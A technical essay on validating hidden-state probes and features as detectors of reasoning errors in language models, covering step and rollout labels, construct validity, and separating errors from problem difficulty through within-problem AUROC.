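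Now suppose the model stops after step 2 and answers 784. The answer is wrong, and the slip is still in step 1. But some continuations from step 1 might have corrected the slip, while none did once the model had written 784. In that case, step 2 is the first step after which no continuation succeeds, even though it contains no new mistake.

### What final-answer and step labels leave out

A final-answer label marks a whole solution right or wrong by its last answer. A program can easily assign this label by comparing the answer with a reference, but how well the label reflects the reasoning depends on the problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the earliest error in solutions that open models had written. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an invalid step on the grade-school problems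 of GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH.

On Omni-MATH, a feature that identified every flawed solution perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.482 + 0.518/2 = 0.74 against final-answer labels. It would score high on all the solutions with wrong answers, and equally high on the 51.8% of right-answer solutions that are flawed. On GSM8K, the same feature would reach 0.98. A researcher who had only final-answer labels for hard problems could easily discard the feature.

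A step label marks a single reasoning step as valid or invalid. It is closer to what most people mean by a reasoning error, but experts do not always agree on the label. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three of them agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of those without errors but only 47.8% of those with errors. The discarded solutions were presumably among the hardest to judge, so a feature's accuracy on the rest may overstate its accuracy on the full set.

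Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is debatable. If a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still produce a wrong answer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first invalid step. This avoids ambiguous labels, but it also makes every invalid step in the data the last one in its chain.

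*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but not if it only restates the error. A step counted as wrong for this reason gets the same error type as the original error. Under this rule, step 2 of the farm solution would be an arithmetic error even though its calculation, 392 × 2 = 784, is correct.

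Long solutions need a further rule, because models often correct their own earlier errors. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) count steps as wrong if they build on an earlier error, and as right again once the model corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. They also tested three process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. All the test solutions had correct final answers, but some contained errors that the model writing the solution had later corrected. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%.

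Yang, He and colleagues read this as a weakness of the reward models. Some of it may only be a difference in definition, because a detector of invalid steps should flag a solution that contains one. *InT* (2026), which trains models to repair their own reasoning, counts an error as critical only if no later step corrects or disputes it. The farm solution contains no critical error by that definition.

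### Labels from continuations

Experts are expensive, so many researchers label steps by sampling. They cut a solution after a given step, have a model write K continuations from there, and count how many reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out the two usual versions:

soft label = (number of correct continuations) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is correct, otherwise 0

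If 3 of 8 continuations from step 1 of the farm solution correct the missing ten and reach 804, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The hard label therefore marks the step as correct, even though it contains 147 + 255 = 392. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this fault. The opposite fault occurs when a valid step is marked incorrect because the problem is too hard for the model that writes the continuations.

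*SCAN* (2025) concludes that a detector trained on such labels estimates the completing model's chance of reaching the answer, which differs significantly from whether the step is correct. The labels depend on the completing model. When Yang, He and colleagues had two models label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions, the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower in longer solutions. A step's validity cannot depend on which model continues it, so wherever the two labels differed, at least one was wrong.

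Planted errors also show that a solution can contain a false statement and still reach the right answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment that altered one step of a correct solution, cut the solution there and had the model continue. In 45.3% of cases the model reached the right answer without mentioning the altered step, and in 26.9% it corrected the step. The remaining 27.8% ended in a wrong answer. Final-answer labels would therefore mark 72% of these solutions as right, although every one contains an error.

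### Arithmetic slips and invalid inferences

An invalid step can be a miscalculation or a bad inference. A model that answered the farm problem with 147 × 2 + 255 = 549 would have calculated correctly but failed to charge for Tuesday's boxes. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) calls an error computational if the model gets the relationships between the quantities right but the arithmetic wrong, and structural if it gets the relationships wrong. Computational errors can be found by redoing the arithmetic, but finding structural errors requires reading the problem.

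Arithmetic may also be a small part of what goes wrong. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 230 logical and reasoning errors, 185 failures to understand the problem, and 135 errors in arithmetic and algebra, only 61 of them wrong numerical calculations. The mix depends on the problems, and here 69 of the misunderstandings were misread figures, tables or charts. Still, a feature that responded only to wrong calculations would miss most of these errors, and "reasoning error" would be too broad a name for it.

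Wrong operators also do more damage than wrong numbers. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), inserting a wrong number into a solution lowered accuracy by about 60% regardless of its position. Replacing an operator, such as a plus with a minus, lowered accuracy by 70% to 81%, with the larger drop when the change was in the last of four steps. A feature that tracked damage to the answer would therefore respond more strongly to operator changes, while one that tracked wrong calculations would not be expected to, provided that the altered step was calculated correctly with its new operator.

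The expert labels in *ProcessBench* cannot show which kind of error a feature detects. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors as examples, but did not ask them to record the type because classifying errors this way seemed intractable. The data can therefore support the feature label "first invalid step", but "arithmetic error" would require someone to go through the errors again and record their types.

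### Failures that no continuation can rescue

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues define errors by whether a model's continuations reach the right answer, then test what probes trained on other labels can detect. They sampled 144,000 attempts (traces) at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B). They cut each wrong trace at about every second step and had the same model write 8 or 16 continuations (rollouts) from each cut. The share of rollouts that succeed estimates V, the chance of reaching the right answer from that point.

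A single estimate is noisy, so the team also looks ahead. The best reachable value at step t is the highest V at that step or any later one in the trace:

V*ₜ = max V over steps t, t + 1, …, T

Here is an invented trace, in which step 0 is the problem before any reasoning.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts that succeed | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
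| Best reachable value | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The failing step is the first at which the best reachable value is 0.1 or less, which here is step 4. No rollout succeeded from step 2, but some succeeded from step 3, so the failures from step 2 must have been due to bad luck or temporary confusion. With a threshold of 0.1, one success in 16 rollouts (0.0625) is too few to call a point recoverable, but one in 8 (0.125) is enough.

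This gives three types of failure. A trace is a capability gap if the best reachable value is 0.1 or less at step 0. It is a near miss if the value stays above 0.1 to the end, so that another attempt at the last stretch could have succeeded. The third type starts out recoverable but is ruined by one step. At 8B, 53% of wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% were ruined by one step, and 9% were near misses.

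These types describe a model under particular sampling conditions. Each rollout stopped at 4,096 tokens, and such limits affect how many problems a model solves. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a small model solved 0% of one set of problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with a limit of 8,192. A rollout also counts as a success if it reaches the right answer by an invalid argument.

Subhnil and colleagues then used final-answer labels to train a probe, a small transformer that reads the hidden states step by step and predicts whether the answer will be correct. They count a wrong trace as missed if, at the last step, the probe still gives it at least a 50% chance of being right. At 8B, the probe missed 81% of the traces ruined by one step, 80% of the capability gaps and 47% of the near misses. A probe that misses this many can still be well calibrated, because only about 17% of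 all the 8B traces were wrong and a sensible forecast starts with a high probability of a correct answer.

The probe did worst on traces ruined by a single step, where someone who called it an "error detector" would probably expect it to do best. At 8B, it was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss these traces than near misses after the team controlled for trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start. At 4B, the difference was only 3.7 points, below the minimum of 8 that the team had set in advance.

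A second probe, trained on the same hidden states but with the rollout success rates of the wrong traces as labels, reversed the order. At 8B, the first probe scored a randomly chosen ruined trace above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. Rollout labels would be expected to produce this order, because near misses by definition still have successful rollouts at the end. But the two probes also differed in which steps they used, how they weighted the steps and how long they trained, so Subhnil and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the labels alone. Either way, how a probe ranks the seriousness of failures depends partly on how it was trained.

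The team also tested how much of this requires hidden states. Their text baseline is a classifier that uses eleven simple properties of the written trace, such as how often the model checks or backtracks, where the answer appears and how long the sentences are. It predicted the final-answer label with an AUROC of 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B, compared with 0.81 for the probe at both sizes. Adding the probe's score to the text properties improved the prediction by about 0.04, so the hidden states contain some information that those properties lack. However, the probe's lead over the baseline fell short of the 0.05 that the team had required in advance. This result depended on the choice of baseline, since the probe would have passed at both sizes against a plain logistic regression on the same eleven properties, which reached only 0.75 and 0.74.

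Finding the failing step was harder still. The team compared its probes with a length rule that ignores everything except the number of steps L:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded to a whole number

The fraction f comes from other traces. With f = 0.7, for example, the rule picks step 14 in a trace of 21 steps. The rule works fairly well because the failing step tends to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through. At 4B, it came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained to find that step did so in 46.3% of cases and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. At 8B, the team tested only a probe trained on rollout rates, which scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the rule.

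An average of five probes beat the rule at 4B by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain some information about where a trace fails. The labels rest on 16 or fewer rollouts per point, and when the team relabelled 815 of the traces with more rollouts, 84 changed type. For about half the traces, the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier one. Both faults would make a real signal harder to find. Still, the study establishes that these probes should not be called detectors of the failing step.

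### A network of predictions

Choosing a definition fixes the labels, but not how the feature should behave outside the labelled data. Psychologists specify the expected behaviour of a construct with a nomological network, a set of laws that relate the construct to other things. For Cronbach and Meehl, explaining what a construct is means stating these laws. The laws may connect observations with each other, a construct with observations, or constructs with each other, and at least some must lead to testable predictions.

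People who use a construct also have to share roughly the same network. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, person A uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while person B also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness may convince A that it does not. Researchers can disagree about the farm solution in the same way. If a feature fires on step 1, that supports the label "error" for researchers who use the word to mean an invalid step, but counts against it for those who mean a wrong answer.

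We can define the construct "arithmetic error in an addition step" as a step in the model's own solution that states the wrong total for the numbers it adds. Choosing the wrong numbers to add is a different error. The table gives eight predictions that follow from this definition and from what researchers already know about models' mistakes.

| Test | Prediction for the feature | What a failure would suggest it tracks |
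|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong sums with equal length and carries | Stronger on the wrong sums | Difficulty or length |
| A very easy sum with a wrong total, such as 5 + 8 = 16 | Fires | Hard sums only |
| A correct total to which the model gave a low probability | Stays quiet | Surprise |
| A correct sum that uses a wrong earlier total, such as 392 + 100 = 492 | Stays quiet | Being off course |
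| A correct sum where the problem calls for subtraction | Stays quiet | Failure to solve the problem |
| Slips the model later corrects, and slips it never corrects | Fires on both | The final answer, or a coming correction |
| The same slip in digits and in words | Fires on both | Notation |
| New continuations from just before and just after a flagged step | More succeed from just before | Something that does no harm |

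Some of these failures would refute the label. If the feature fires as strongly on the correct sum 392 + 100 = 492 as on the incorrect 147 + 255 = 392, it does not measure arithmetic error as defined here, however high its AUROC. The last prediction is a weaker test. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gives it some support. When models restarted failed solutions partway through, restarts from before any error succeeded nearly twice as often as restarts from after one. But many other things could produce that pattern, and a model that easily corrects its errors might not show it.

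A prediction can fail even when the feature's label is right. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations. Suppose an "arithmetic error" feature fires on slips when numbers are written as digits but not when they are written as words. The feature may not measure arithmetic error. The theoretical network behind the prediction may be wrong, because the model might add written-out numbers by a different mechanism, in which case the construct should be split in two. Or the experiment may be faulty, for instance because the model rarely makes slips in words and the researcher had too few examples. Splitting the construct is legitimate, but Cronbach and Meehl require new data to test the revised version. Otherwise a researcher could keep any label by narrowing it after each failure.

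### Whether there is enough theory

Freiesleben argued in 2026 that tests of language models' capabilities need such networks, and that researchers should write the network before the test. When a test is named "reasoning", people may expect a model that scores well to have every ability they associate with human reasoning, and a score on a few convenient tasks cannot justify that. A network specifies which tasks belong to the construct and how the construct should relate to other constructs. In Freiesleben's example, borrowed from a theory of human abilities, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If the scores of many models do not follow this pattern, either the test or the network has to change. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because the design of such tests is still immature.

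Nobody may know enough about reasoning in language models to write the network. Freiesleben concedes that the borrowed theory describes people and may not fit models. Borsboom, who defends the causal account of validity, doubted that such relations define more than a few terms even in psychology. Cronbach and Meehl themselves admitted that a very incomplete network leaves a construct "disturbingly loose". Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

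Freiesleben replies that psychologists are limited because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a researcher can easily run another hundred tasks on the same model. This answers only part of the worry, because running more tasks produces more correlations without showing which ones to expect.

For addition, the worry is not very serious. Arithmetic determines which totals are wrong and which sums need a carry, and studies of models' mistakes show where slips tend to occur. That was enough to write eight predictions without a general theory of reasoning. "Invalid inference" is much harder to define. Experts often disagree about where a proof goes wrong, and it is unclear whether an unjustified assumption and a misread condition should activate the same feature. A researcher could still write a network of predictions for one narrow kind of inference, such as concluding "B,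 therefore A" from "if A then B", because logic determines what counts as an error there, as arithmetic does for sums.

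## Separating error from problem difficulty

Problem difficulty is the most important alternative explanation to rule out when testing an error feature, because models make most of their mistakes on hard problems. Hidden states also contain a lot of information about difficulty before the model writes any reasoning.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On about 4,000 problems from a mathematics contest for school students, the probes' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard the students had found each problem, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

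The team also trained probes to predict, before the model began its solution, whether its answer would be right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, these probes averaged 0.84 AUROC over three problem sets. A classifier that only counted the words in the question, with more weight on rare words, reached 0.64, and question length alone reached 0.61. The probes cannot have detected mistakes in the reasoning, because the model had not yet produced any. A probe that reads a finished solution and scores 0.84 may therefore be detecting only what could be predicted before the solution began.

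Longer reasoning weakens this signal, at least for a linear probe. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 on the same hidden states at high effort, so they still contained much of the information.

### Splitting AUROC into two parts

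AUROC compares pairs of attempts, one right and one wrong. In some pairs both attempts are at the same problem, and in others they are at different problems. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut uses this to split the statistic in two. Suppose the score predicts success, so a pair is in the correct order when the right attempt scores higher. Let W be the number of same-problem pairs and w the number of those in the correct order, with ties counting half. Let B and b be the same counts for pairs from different problems. Then

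pooled AUROC = (w + b) / (W + B) = [W / (W + B)] × (w / W) + [B / (W + B)] × (b / B)

If λ stands for W / (W + B), the share of pairs that come from the same problem, this becomes

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

A score that depends only on the problem gives both members of a same-problem pair the same value, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its between-problem AUROC can be higher or lower.

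In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues describe an AI agent that tried two programming tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose we score every attempt by its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1.

| Right attempt from | Wrong attempt from | Pairs | Pairs in the correct order |
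|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

Of the 100 pairs, 18 come from the same task, so λ is 0.18. The within-problem AUROC is 9/18 = 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988. The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. It would be the same with a thousand attempts at each task if the success rates stayed at 0.9 and 0.1. This score looks excellent even though it contains no information about which of the ten attempts at a task went wrong.

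Many studies collect only one attempt per problem. No problem then has both a right and a wrong attempt, so there are no same-problem pairs, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC equals the between-problem AUROC. A high value is not evidence against the feature, because a real error detector would also score well. But a detector of hard problems could score well too, so the value cannot distinguish between the two.

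Collecting more attempts does not fix this if the researcher still pools them; the within-problem AUROC has to be calculated separately. If half the attempts at each of M problems are correct, λ is 1/M, so it shrinks as problems are added. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found a λ of 0.00068 for 500 programming tasks with ten attempts each. If a monitor on these tasks went from guessing to perfect discrimination within every task, and its between-task AUROC stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

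### An early signal of success, rebuilt

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reported that a probe on hidden states can predict whether a model will answer correctly after only four tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84. The model made one attempt, limited to 512 tokens, at each of 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A baseline combining the model's uncertainty about its next token with the length of the text so far never exceeded 0.59. David concluded that the model assesses its own chances very early.

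Neither comparison measures how hard the question is. The main model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. From these rates, we calculate that a predictor using only a problem's group would reach an AUROC of 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, but each group still contained problems from two difficulty levels. With one attempt per problem, these data can't show whether any of the probe's predictive power would remain if difficulty were held fully constant.

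Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 public solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 problems. He scored each solution by the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right, without using the text of the solution or the question. For 92% of the problems, only one other attempt was available. The score still reached an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes on hidden states.

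Because this predictor leaves each attempt out of its own average, wrong attempts always score higher than right ones within a problem. For example, if nine of ten attempts are right, each right attempt scores 8/9 and the wrong one scores 9/9. The predictor's within-problem AUROC is therefore 0 by construction, so researchers should compare a feature's within-problem AUROC with 0.5, not 0.

Bulut then rebuilt David's probe using another team's release of 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut ran these solutions through a compressed copy of the model to obtain the hidden states, and trained a probe on the first four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, almost the same as David's. On the 22 problems with a good mix of right and wrong attempts, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed close to chance at all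 ten points Bulut tested between 4 and 512 tokens.

The rebuilt probe matches David's result at four tokens but not later. Its pooled AUROC had fallen to 0.586 by the sixteenth token and was around 0.55 from the thirty-second, whereas David's stayed near 0.8 past the hundredth. The rebuild used a different model and a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 512. Under David's shorter limit, some answers count as wrong because they were too long to finish. Hidden states might carry information about expected length for longer than they carry other information about difficulty, but this is only a guess. Bulut's result establishes that a pooled AUROC of 0.85 can appear with no detectable within-problem signal, but not that David's own probe lacked one.

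A probe trained on pooled data can also miss information about errors that the hidden states contain. Using differences between problems is the easiest way to reduce its training loss, so it mostly learns difficulty. After seeing the main results, Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its AUROC was at chance after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. At four tokens, the signal came almost entirely from three of them, which had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92.

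Those three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered almost without reasoning. In the third, right and wrong attempts had similar lengths, and the difference seems to lie in their content. Failure can therefore be detectable early in an attempt, but this was rare in these data, and usually the model had skipped working through the solution.

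### Signals that remain within a problem

A solution seldom contains a mistake after four tokens, so a probe at that point can only forecast one. Bulut's result is therefore weak evidence about a feature that reads a completed step. Work on agents suggests that timing matters. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of two open models during the first ten turns of programming tasks, and found average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. In a different set of 63,657 runs, the AUROC of a predictor based on visible behaviour, such as error messages and repetition, rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures come from the same runs, so easy runs dropping out did not cause the rise.

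Even with complete solutions, the effect can be small. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares finished attempts at the same problem, and Bulut notes that some of its effects are as small as d = 0.13. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a somewhat larger signal on factual questions. Its probes had within-question AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637 for two models, 0.07 to 0.24 below their overall AUROCs. Within questions, the probes did no better than counting how often the model gave the same answer, and picking the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote.

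Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a clearer signal and examined what might explain it. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. Each question listed facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of each answer and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

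On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. But prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required reached 0.686 on their own. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. On these questions, the token probabilities combined with six facts about the question scored 0.681, the hidden states scored 0.683, and all of them together scored 0.734. Adding the hidden states thus raised the score by 0.053, but the interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so it remained unresolved whether they improved prediction across questions.

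Kirin tested the probe on 73 pairs of answers, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, which used token probabilities and question features. Question difficulty cannot explain the probe's result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

However, classifiers that used only the visible text, not hidden states, did as well. One that only counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, and a fine-tuned language model picked it in 72%.

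The signal may not concern logical errors either. Kirin found that the wrong answer came sooner than the right one in 185 of the 237 such pairs in the second set. The probe chose correctly 76% of the time in those pairs and 52% of the time in the other 52 pairs. Kirin suggests that the model reaches wrong answers too quickly, and that this is already detectable in the first 48 tokens. The check came after the main result and 52 pairs is a small sample, but "about to answer too soon" fits the evidence better than "logical error".

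The result also did not carry over to grade-school mathematics or to a related version of the model. The table gives Bulut and Kirin's within-problem results with 95% intervals.

| Probe | Text it reads | Within-problem AUROC | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, trained across problems | First 4 tokens, MATH | 0.496 | 0.466 to 0.527 |
| Bulut, problem averages removed | First 32 tokens, MATH | 0.556 | 0.522 to 0.588 |
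| Kirin, main model | First 48 tokens, logic | 0.740 | 0.636 to 0.831 |
| Kirin, main model | First 96 tokens, GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.450 to 0.613 |
| Kirin, sister model | First 32 tokens, logic | 0.57 | 0.462 to 0.673 |

The last two intervals include chance but also values high enough to be useful, so those results are inconclusive. The sister model often used its first 32 tokens to make up more answer options instead of reasoning, so there was little reasoning for a probe to detect.

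### Leaked answers, token limits and shared questions

Kirin's paper rewrites earlier versions and describes the faults that inflated their results. The earlier test used all the text before the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER", on the assumption that the model had not answered yet. An audit found that in 871 of 1,557 answers (56%), the reasoning had already stated the correct conclusion. A probe could therefore have been checking a stated conclusion rather than predicting one.

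Kirin cut each GSM8K solution at the final-answer line or the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, to keep that number out of the text. But this cut solutions short when they reached the correct number and let the others run on to the final-answer line. The length of the text therefore depended on the label, and a probe could learn the label from the length.

Most of the apparent GSM8K errors under the 224-token limit must have been solutions cut off by the limit. Only 60.6% of answers counted as correct with 224 tokens, but with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. A tight limit makes error harder to separate from difficulty, because hard problems usually take longer to solve. It also labels solutions as wrong when they may contain no wrong step. David's 512-token limit raises the same doubt, because 566 of the 1,500 attempts reached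 it before finishing.

Another fault was how an earlier paper divided its data. It built several rows from each question and assigned the rows at random to training and testing, so the same question could appear in both. A probe can then recognise a question from training and predict the same outcome. Hidden states make this easy. The probes of EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues could tell which software project a task came from with an AUROC of up to 1.00. All attempts at a question therefore have to go in the same set, either training or testing.

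Kirin also found a less obvious error in the baseline comparison. The combined probe compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features, which left the simple features with almost no weight. Comparing "hidden states plus baseline" with "hidden states" would then show no difference, whatever the baseline contained. Kirin's later tests compress only the hidden states and add the other features afterwards.

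### What to put in a question-only baseline

When each problem has only one attempt, or too few problems have mixed outcomes, a researcher can still measure how much the feature adds to a question-only baseline, a predictor given only the problem and not the attempt. The result depends heavily on how good the baseline is.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built four such baselines for 784 factual questions, using each question's words, its subject, a rough category of expected difficulty, and simple counts such as its length. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. On facts from before the model's training cutoff, the gain was 3.0 points, but on the obscure facts among these, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. Accuracy varied by three to six points between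 test folds, so none of these differences is strong evidence that the probe is better or worse than the baseline.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, was an exception. Its probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on two public sets of trivia questions. On one of those sets, the margin was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and only 5.8 points for a larger Qwen model, so model size does not seem to explain the difference.

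Kazei's probes read the hidden state before the first token of the answer, when the state is the same for every attempt at a question. The probes are therefore question-only in Bulut's sense, and their within-problem AUROC could only be 0.5. Llama's 25-point margin means that the wording of a question is a poor guide to what this model knows and that the hidden state is a much better one, but the margin is not evidence of error detection.

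The baseline should therefore also include the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which may capture difficulty for that model better than any description of the question. When Kirin added it, the baseline on the harder logic questions rose from 0.681 to 0.709. The first 48 tokens of the answer still improved the prediction by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089). This is modest evidence for a signal that arises during the attempt, though stronger than a comparison with text features alone would give.

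Bulut tested whether 15 summaries of a model's uncertainty and hidden states over the first 512 tokens improved on a baseline containing the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five counts from its text and the identity of the model. Bulut fixed the rules in advance and used two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. Adding the summaries raised the AUROC on held-out problems from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test, which had only 33 attempts at 17 problems, could have missed a fairly large effect. Both models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and larger models at full precision might behave differently. This test is much weaker evidence than the within-problem comparison on the 22 problems.

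A feature's score alone is little evidence of how much it adds to other predictors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models for the identifiers of known security weaknesses and trained probes to detect invented identifiers. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states alone reached an AUROC of 0.944. A baseline that combined the question with the visible response and its token probabilities reached 0.989, and adding the hidden states raised this by 0.0016. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states added 0.060 when the baseline included only the chosen option from the response, and 0.039 when it included the full response.

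These baselines contain more than the question, so they test more than difficulty. The first task also left almost no room for improvement. Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for the baseline, the hidden states alone and the two combined, along with the gain over the baseline. All four are necessary because a weak baseline makes the gain look large. When they removed the token probabilities and similar signals from the baseline, the hidden states appeared to add more, even though the combined predictor performed worse.

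Some researchers instead statistically subtract the effect of difficulty from the feature's score, as Subhnil and colleagues did alongside their text baseline. This removes only the effect of the difficulty they measured. If a problem's official difficulty level is a rough guide to how hard it is for the model, much of the effect of difficulty stays in the score.

### Running the within-problem comparison

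To hold difficulty fixed, the researcher has the model attempt each problem several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. Only problems with both a right and a wrong attempt can be used. For a problem that the model solves with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both outcomes is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 32 attempts |
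|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.98 | 8% | 18% | 48% |

Four attempts are plenty for problems of medium difficulty but far too few for problems the model nearly always solves. Using a pilot to pick suitable problems takes less compute than making more attempts at every problem. For one group of problems, Bulut made six short trial attempts at each and kept the problems with one to five successes. The main study should use new attempts, because a problem chosen for its mixed pilot results will look more evenly balanced between success and failure in the pilot than it really is.

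The researcher then calculates the AUROC within each mixed problem and averages the results, which can reasonably be weighted in more than one way. A problem with 128 right and 128 wrong attempts has 16,384 pairs, while one with 255 right attempts and one wrong attempt has 255. If every pair counts equally, the balanced problem has about 64 times the influence. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) counts every question equally. Bulut weighted problems by their number of failures and, as a check, by their number of pairs, which gave 0.496 and 0.515 for the rebuilt probe. The choice made little difference there, but researchers should make it before they see the results. It also helps to publish the AUROC for each problem, because an average near 0.5 hid the three problems in Bulut's data where the signal was strong.

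Confidence intervals should come from resampling problems, not attempts. A thousand attempts at twenty problems are closer to twenty independent observations than to a thousand. To check the result against chance, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues shuffle the right and wrong labels within each problem and recalculate. They also give the standard deviation that such shuffling would produce. With R right and F wrong attempts at each problem, and sums over the mixed problems, it is

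σ = √(Σ RF(R + F + 1) / 12) / Σ RF

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a mean within-problem AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.8σ, where σ is the standard error of that mean. With 50 problems and five right and five wrong attempts at each, σ is 0.027 and the smallest AUROC the study can detect at that rate is 0.576. With nine right attempts and one wrong one at each problem, σ is 0.045 and the smallest detectable AUROC is 0.626. These figures assume that the feature works about equally well on every problem. If it doesn't, the real uncertainty is larger, and resampling the problems will show this.

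Reports of a feature should give its pooled AUROC, within-problem AUROC and λ together, as EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues recommend. The gap between the two AUROCs shows how much worse the feature does when the problem is held constant.

If few problems have mixed outcomes, more attempts at the problems closest to a 50% success rate will usually help most, though harder or easier problems may also be needed. GSM8K was a poor choice for Kirin's model, which got about 94% of the readable answers right. The first test had 21 wrong held-out answers, below the minimum of 30 that Kirin had set in advance, and a new test on 2,000 problems was also inconclusive. When more data cannot be collected, the next best evidence is a gain over a strong question-only baseline. If that gain is also uncertain, the feature has not passed the test, and its label should not refer to error.

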